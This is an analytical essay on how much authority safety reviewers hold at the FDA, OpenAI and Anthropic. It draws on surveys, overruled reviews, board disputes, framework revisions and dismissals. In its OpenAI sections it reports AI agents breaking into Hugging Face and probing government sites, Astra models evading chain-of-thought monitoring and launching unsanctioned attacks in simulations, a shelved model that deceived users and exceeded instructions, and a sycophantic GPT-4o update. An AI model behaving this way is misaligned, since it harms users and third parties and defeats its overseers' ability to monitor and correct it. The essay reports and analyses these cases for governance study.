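In late 2002 the inspector general's staff sent a questionnaire to 846 reviewers in the drug centre, and 47% answered. Of those who answered, 18%, or about 72 people, said they had felt pressure to approve or recommend a drug "despite reservations about its safety, efficacy, or quality". Even if none of the others had felt such pressure, those 72 would be more than 8% of everyone asked.

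The HHS Office of Inspector General found one documented disagreement in the files for the 15 novel drugs that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2001. Yet 21% of respondents said that the work environment left little or no room for differing scientific opinions, and a third of respondents to the drug centre's own survey were uncomfortable expressing theirs. The Office thought that reviewers might keep quiet for fear of slowing things down, so the lack of documented disagreement was poor evidence that they agreed.

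The same report concluded that the review process was sound and science-based. Of the reviewers who responded, 78% were confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs worked, and 64% in its decisions on safety. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, later obtained the full results under freedom of information law. In *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals*, PEER objected that the official report had led with reviewers' confidence. PEER also described the survey as previously unpublished, though the 2003 report had printed the 18% figure. The full results added that only 17% of respondents thought to a "great extent" that the agency had adequate procedures for handling scientific disagreements, according to PEER's *FDA Scientist Survey Summary*.

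PEER and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, ran a wider survey in 2006. They wrote to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies, or 17%. They asked whether anyone had told the scientists, for non-scientific reasons, to "inappropriately exclude or alter" technical information or their own conclusions in an FDA document. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006) records that 145 people said yes, more than half of whom chose "seldom". The advertised figure of 18.4% leaves out everyone who ticked "not applicable", and including them lowers it to 15%. In the same survey, 36% disagreed that they could openly raise public health concerns inside the agency without fear of retaliation.

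In a news report that GMWatch republished as *1073 scientists at FDA tell of outside pressures* (2006), an FDA spokeswoman called the survey "highly unscientific" and said it had leading questions. The response rate was 17%, and the people who replied may well have been unusually unhappy, a problem that also affects Boeing's survey of its certification engineers. But the survey repeated the inspector general's question about pressure to approve, and 19% of respondents in the drug centre said yes, close to the 18% in the inspector general's earlier survey. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS 2006 Food and Drug Administration Survey* (2006) treats this agreement as a sign that its results were reliable.

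The two figures are less helpful for detecting change, because the question in both surveys was whether someone had *ever* felt pressure. A reviewer who had one bad experience in 1995 would answer yes both times. A question about the past twelve months would have been much better. When the group surveyed the agency again in 2011, more than twice as many respondents thought the FDA was moving in the right direction, although many still worried about outside influence (GBH's *FDA scientists feel a little better about where they work* (2012)).

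### From unused procedures to published dissent

In November 2004 the drug centre began piloting a procedure for scientific disputes, which let any employee request a review of a decision that might seriously harm public health. But the centre's director helped decide whether the case deserved a hearing, appointed the panel's chair, and made the final decision. A new Drug Safety Oversight Board could also settle disputes between offices, but it too reported to the director. GAO found that nobody had used either route by February 2006. Given Vioxx and the antidepressant dispute, a lack of disagreement seems an unlikely explanation.

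A 2007 law requires the FDA, when it approves a drug, to prepare a file that records disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. The agency must publish much of that file. Managers can overrule a reviewer's finished scientific review but may not alter it, so any objection stays on record in the reviewer's own words.

The first famous test was eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, because the body cannot make a protein called dystrophin. The main study by the drug's maker, Sarepta, included 12 boys, who had on average less than 1% of the normal amount of dystrophin after about three and a half years of treatment. The review team did not think this was enough to predict a benefit, and in April 2016 a majority of the outside advisers found the evidence insufficient.

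Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official beneath her, filed a formal appeal, calling the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". He also recorded Woodcock's concern that Sarepta might not be able to afford further research without an approval. A review board examined the dispute, and the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. The agency approved the drug that September and published the memos.

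Woodcock had serious reasons to approve the drug. The disease is fatal, the boys had few other options, and the drug seemed fairly safe. The law allows accelerated approval when a laboratory measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs a further trial to confirm it. How much dystrophin was enough was a matter of judgement, and she had the authority to decide. But the confirming trial, due to finish in 2020, was still incomplete at the start of 2025. Such delays favour the company, because it can sell the drug before the benefit is confirmed.

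The dispute over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was more about process. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. Further analysis suggested that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's statistical reviewer did not think the evidence was adequate, and in November 2020 none of the 11 outside advisers voted that it was. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, relying instead on evidence that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Nobody had asked the advisers to vote on that argument. The head of the statistics office recorded her disagreement, and three of the advisers resigned.

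In 2022 two congressional committees reported that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had not documented all of their contacts. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage of aducanumab largely to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Two later drugs that clear amyloid did slow Alzheimer's modestly in large trials. Those results make the scientific reasoning behind the approval look more reasonable than it did in 2021, though they don't show that aducanumab itself worked.

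Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's centre for biological products, twice overruled his reviewers on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne that Sarepta also makes. In June 2023 he approved it for boys aged four and five who could still walk, against the reviewers' recommendation. The outside advisers had supported approval by eight votes to six. That autumn a larger trial missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks extended the approval to older boys, including those who could no longer walk, overruling the review team and two senior officials. He explained why in a published memo. Some secondary measures in the trial, such as how quickly boys could get up from the floor, favoured the treatment, and he was reluctant to make families wait while the disease did irreversible damage.

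In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta's treatment. The FDA had the company briefly halt shipments in July. In November it withdrew the approval for patients who cannot walk and added a boxed warning about liver damage. The reviewers had mainly argued that there was too little evidence of benefit in this group. The deaths did not prove that, but a risk of fatal liver failure is much harder to justify when the benefit is uncertain.

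The reviewers wrote down their objections and the FDA published them, so anyone can compare what each side expected with what happened. Doctors and insurers could read the objections before deciding how to use the drugs. The record also protects the officials, since a later trial may show they were right. None of this was possible with Vioxx until Graham testified, after the drug was off the market.

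Publication has not stopped overrides. It also gives a lopsided view, because the law requires these files to be published only for approved drugs. If a manager rejects a drug that the reviewers wanted to approve, the public may never see their argument. An outsider who counted published overrides would therefore mostly find cases in which officials were more lenient than their staff.

### Staff losses and faster reviews since 2025

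In March 2025 the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees. The department said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on staff who arrange meetings, negotiate fees and write policy. Marks resigned that month after officials told him to leave or be fired. His dispute with the health secretary was about vaccines, not Elevidys.

The drug centre then went through several leaders in a few months. George Tidmarsh became director in July and resigned in November. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's reviews of cancer drugs, replaced him and announced his retirement about three weeks later. Rapid turnover makes it harder for reviewers to rely on support from above, as staff of the old drug safety office had told GAO. But it is weak evidence of whether anyone pressed a reviewer to approve a particular drug.

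The clearest new source of time pressure is the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which the FDA introduced in June 2025. The agency aims to decide on a drug with a voucher within one to two months of receiving the final application. In the inspector general's survey, 58% of respondents had thought six months was too short for a priority review. The FDA argues that a shorter review need not involve less work, because companies will submit some material in advance and a team of experts will examine the application together. This may be true, and some drugs are easy to judge.

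The published files for these drugs will help test the argument if people read them with the 2003 findings in mind. Few recorded disagreements could mean that the reviewers agreed, or that they didn't have time to develop an objection and write it down.

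## OpenAI: safety review and release decisions, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI doesn't have to publish its reviewers' objections to the products it releases, whereas the FDA must do so for the drugs it approves. Outsiders have therefore learned about OpenAI's internal disagreements mainly from former directors, departing staff, lawsuits and leaks. These sources tend to overrepresent conflict, because a reviewer who got a launch plan changed has little reason to contact a reporter, while the company's own announcements tend to play down disagreement.

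### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the time before its release in March 2023 on safety work. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. No law required OpenAI to wait. The delay is good evidence that safety staff had effective authority then, although OpenAI also needed some of those months to turn the model into a product.

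OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases beforehand. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the trial to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used OpenAI's model. It then confirmed that it had, and that the board approved the trial only later.

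Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian trial from an employee who stopped one of them after a board meeting. That winter, according to Hagey, Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The following year, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

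Much of this account comes from people who later tried to remove Altman. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after that attempt, rejected Toner's criticisms in The Economist and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". But Microsoft confirmed the Indian trial, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Altman.

The safety board's formal authority did not change, but it was weak in practice because a partner could start first and get approval afterwards. Boeing similarly built 787 wings without lightning protection before the FAA had agreed. This may not be erosion, since it is unclear whether the board had ever been stronger. A list of overrides would have missed these cases because nobody had asked the reviewers. Toner found the missing approvals simply by asking for the documents.

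### The board's removal of Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Its formal stop authority was very strong, because it could replace any executive who ignored a reviewer.

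The board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

People still disagree about whether safety concerns led the board to remove Altman. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible to know how well they worked. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, but OpenAI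 published only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision.

These accounts are compatible, because directors who cannot trust what they hear about safety reviews may remove a chief executive for lack of candour without objecting to any particular product.

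The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman and did so, but they could not sustain the dismissal because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors weakened their position further by explaining almost nothing to staff or investors, and a board that published its reasons might have done better. The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board could veto a single model's release, since few people would resign over a month's delay. It probably reduced the effective authority of later boards, because every new director knows what happened to the previous ones.

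### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

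The promise was vaguer than it sounded, because OpenAI had not published a timetable and could have intended to deliver most of the computing power in later years. The amount was also a share of what the company had in mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, a team that received everything it was promised would be using only 2% of the total.

Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his departure. A few days later he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply.

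The team had no formal authority over releases, so closing it did not reduce the formal authority of safety staff. The shortage of computing power may still have reduced their effective authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has influence only when they know something the boss does not, and AI safety researchers need computing power to gain that knowledge. The refused requests for computing power are therefore stronger evidence of lost authority than Leike's resignation, which might have reflected a disagreement about research priorities. An auditor could compare how much computing power the team requested with how much it received.

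The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the agreements. The threat of losing shares made former employees' earlier silence poor evidence that they had been content, though it gave no one the power to overrule a reviewer.

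### Less time to test

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the week that Sutskever and Leike left. In July, The Washington Post reported that the staff responsible for testing the model for catastrophic risks had squeezed the work into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said the tests had been sufficient, though the company was rethinking how it did them.

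There is no report of a manager refusing a tester's request for more time. The invitations matter more than the length of the test because they suggest that nobody expected the results to change the launch date. If so, the testers had little real authority over that launch, whatever the rules allowed.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's new models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems at the time, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness and had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. That is plausible for dangers OpenAI already knew to test for. Automated tests are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought of, and the long GPT-4 tests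 had found such dangers. Shorter testing doesn't change a reviewer's formal authority to stop a launch, but it leaves them with less evidence for doing so.

Later that month, on 25 April, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. On 2 May, the company published an unusually detailed account of the episode, in which it said that going ahead was "the wrong call".

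This was close to an override, although the testers had expressed unease and had not formally objected. Because the numbers favoured the launch, the testers in practice bore the burden of proof. OpenAI then promised to block launches over such qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good. That promise increased the testers' formal authority, but whether it increased their authority in practice will only become clear the next time their concerns conflict with the numbers.

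### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, added formal authority where there had been very little. It created the Safety Advisory Group and set a clear rule that OpenAI would release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower in every category the framework tracked.

Under the new rule in the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI rates what a model can do and then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. This is arguably more honest, since the old scores, which took safeguards into account, also depended on judgement. But a reviewer can no longer point to a score above the limit and must instead persuade colleagues that the safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as a potentially catastrophic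 risk, and said it would address it through its usage policies and other rules. Reviewers therefore lost a formal ground for stopping a model under the framework.

The most controversial addition was the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected system. The argument for it is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, withholding it may do a careful company great harm and protect almost nobody. Critics feared a race to the bottom. The clause limits that risk by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, so two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. A careful company could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

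The clause reduces reviewers' formal authority, but it is not evidence that their effective authority has fallen until OpenAI uses it. Outsiders should be able to tell when that happens, because OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had used the clause.

The company's conduct that summer was more cautious than the criticism of the framework might suggest. In June 2025 it postponed its first open-weight model in years (one that anybody can download and modify). Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI's open model is delayed*, quotes Altman as saying that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July Altman postponed the model again, this time for more safety tests, because the company could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, and outside experts reviewed their method. The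 model came out in August. The first delay had nothing to do with stop authority, but the second is evidence of effective authority, so a simple count of delays would be misleading.

Also in July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The company applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted lighter safeguards, the opposite of what Michalek described at Moody's.

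### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after its top safety executive left, according to Gulf News. The first members included Altman, so the committee could hardly act as a check on him. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board with the power to delay launches. Peters, writing for The Verge, listed its members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and the chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter. D'Angelo was the only director still on the board who had voted to remove Altman.

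The restructuring of October 2025 strengthened the legal basis for this power. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to challenge the change in court in return for certain terms. The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company, as Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* also records. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see the board's information.

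This clearly increased the committee's formal authority. Later management cannot quietly drop the arrangement, because the attorneys general can enforce it. But the committee is less separate from the company than its place in the structure suggests, since its other three members also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring.

In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee could ask for a release to wait until the company had put certain protections in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Some confidentiality is reasonable, as directors may speak more freely in private, but disclosing how many times the committee has delayed a release would reveal little confidential information. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee's new formal authority has become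 effective.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which tested the company's willingness to halt development. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that some AI safety experts thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development temporarily. OpenAI paused part of its training, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources towards safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment research was among the first to move.

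If the framework required the pause, a reviewer can demand another in similar circumstances, but if management chose to pause, the next decision is again up to management. The pause alone therefore does not show that either formal or effective authority has changed.

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the cyber rating mentioned earlier, as TechSpot reported in August. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, first to customers in a programme called Daybreak (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, from Constellation Research). Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes the company's plan to extend it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days". A restriction that lasts days is weak evidence of effective stop authority, but the slower development before the release and the safeguards OpenAI added in that time are better evidence.

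OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, to catch misconduct. In the documents that came with the model, OpenAI reported against its own interest that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which researchers had told the models to try, and OpenAI's wider tests found Astra less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. However, Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Someone inside OpenAI evidently had effective authority to get an unwelcome result published, which is useful, but this did not stop the release.

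On 12 September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was a lot to do on safety and alignment first. The decision postponed the pressure of a public share price, which Froeba thought had mattered at Moody's, but it didn't change formal or effective stop authority.

OpenAI paused training a second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restart. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it was confident enough, and the pause came amid public alarm and pressure from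 lawmakers, which make stopping easier.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

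The cancellation is the best public evidence that stop authority at OpenAI was working. The model was nearly ready, and the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. These reactions count against the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. The company also gave a test result as its reason, and no accident involving this model had forced it to act.

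Cancelling the release was easier than withholding a model that customers would have wanted, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Commercial and safety staff may have wanted the same thing. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so cancelling the release did not mean giving up the underlying investment. The decision supports the view that reviewers had effective authority in September 2026, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed who recommended cancellation and whether anyone senior argued for going ahead.

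Jackson gave OpenAI credit but still thought it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding. He pointed to its repeated failures to contain its models and to the weeks it seemingly took to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He objects to relying on internal stop authority at all, even when it works.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning and was the main technical contact for METR when OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and on an effort to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

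OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not publish the policies or say what each person had done.

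The three replied on 8 October with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information for an article about a new, less monitorable design for OpenAI's models. They say the leak damaged their work, and that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

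Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He says the reason, given only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

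Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email account. She says she had permission to use it for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

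These accounts are compatible with OpenAI's. An employee can have an honest view of what the rules permit and still break them, and a company with dangerous technology has strong reasons to be strict about information. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. That helps explain how the two sides could disagree about the rules, though it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear.

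A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that a memo he had sent to directors about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal. The two disputes, two years apart, suggest that the boundary between consulting outsiders and leaking was still unclear to some safety staff in 2026, but they do not show that OpenAI used the boundary as a pretext.

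No public account suggests that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang or Balesni for trying to stop a release. The dismissals did not remove any committee's powers, so they show no change in formal authority, but they bear indirectly on effective authority. OpenAI lost people who produced evidence that a reviewer might need, including Korbak's work on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and the colleagues who stayed may have become more cautious.

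The three make this second claim explicitly in their letter. They write that communications about their dismissal have left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that if conduct that was normal in September is grounds for dismissal in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In her own post, Wang warned staff more strongly that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

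Such a chilling effect could be real even if every dismissal was justified, because colleagues who don't know the reasons have to guess what could get them dismissed. Michalek's colleagues at Moody's noticed when he cut his comments after a warning. But the letter came from three people who had just lost their jobs and were describing the mood of an office where they no longer worked. A petition on pacing AI development, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, also suggests that the workforce was not completely fearful. But employees signed it before the dismissals, so the number cannot show how staff felt afterwards.

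OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing anyone's personnel file. The letter asks it to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to reaffirm publicly that they may raise concerns inside and outside the company. It also asks OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI had given METR access to an embarrassing investigation, and METR published a detailed report in late August, which is solid evidence of openness at that time. If evaluators later get narrower access, or employees need a lawyer's approval before answering their questions, the dismissals will look more like the start of erosion.

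It is not publicly known which rules the three broke, whether OpenAI had written those rules down before the conduct, or whether it treated employees outside the safety teams the same way for similar lapses. It is also unclear who ordered the investigation, or whether the executives whose decisions the three had questioned took part in it. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared memo meant for the board, which the three say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the investigation's file and check all of this, which would help to settle the matter.

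## Anthropic: changes to its scaling policy and who can invoke it

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about whether its rules were clear. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a log of the changes, so outsiders can check what a reviewer was entitled to demand on a given date. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Over that period it added requirements to publish its reasoning and removed most of the rules that could have forced it to stop.

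### What a reviewer could invoke

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If safety work fell behind, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy as quoted by PC Gamer. The 2024 and 2025 versions kept a similar rule and clarified who applied it, but the 2026 versions replaced the rule.

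| | September 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | When its safeguards fall behind its models | When a model crosses a capability threshold without the required safeguards | In two competitive situations only |
| Who decides | The board approves the tests in advance | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the trust before going ahead | The same two executives, who inform the board and the trust promptly afterwards |
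| Exceptions | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments | The two executives can approve equivalent interim measures, and Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them | The board and the trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| What Anthropic must publish | Descriptions of significant new models | Key findings from its evaluations and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap |

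Both situations in the last column involve a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as one that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's protections are weaker.

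If two rivals have such models and one is careful but the other is careless, neither rule applies, so a reviewer who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate cannot cite a clause that compels a delay. Even where a rule might apply, a reviewer who wants to stop must now prove that it does, which requires facts about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack those facts.

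### Revisions shortly before a release

Version 2.0 of the policy came out on 15 October 2024, a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which it would test further and prepare its safeguards faster. It said that it had chosen the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that these abilities did not warrant the stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, which gave reviewers a new ground for objecting.

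At the same time, Anthropic admitted four lapses under the old rules, including the late round of tests mentioned earlier. In another, testers had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so the model may have looked weaker than it was. Anthropic responded to that lapse by tracking such gaps, and to the other three by changing or clarifying the policy. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is plausible for 2024 models. But if a company usually fixes a breach by changing the rule, reviewers have less reason to report the next one.

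Two revisions of Anthropic's scaling policy preceded Claude Opus 4, which the company released on 22 May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 protections. Version 2.1, dated 31 March, came five weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. Opus 4 would have been the first model to trigger that commitment. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

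Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. It narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security must protect a model against. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the public version than to obtain a stolen one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it.

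The timing would look much worse if Anthropic's security staff had just reported that they could not meet the old requirement, and much better if they had asked for the change months earlier. Anthropic was otherwise cautious about this release. It applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### The end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than three weeks after it released the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February, Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

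So one of the old thresholds was close to applying and was proving hard to measure. Anthropic could have changed the policy that month either to escape its rules or because it had found them unworkable. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, since Anthropic had already voluntarily provided the main extra document it required, an analysis of the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. The higher thresholds would have been much harder to satisfy.

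Anthropic argued that a lone pause would let careless rivals set the pace. It also said that listing controls in advance for future models had proved "overly rigid". In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Anthropic's own assessment of the old policy. Anthropic concluded that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and had influenced laws in California and New York. However, the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had moved slowly.

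Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm.

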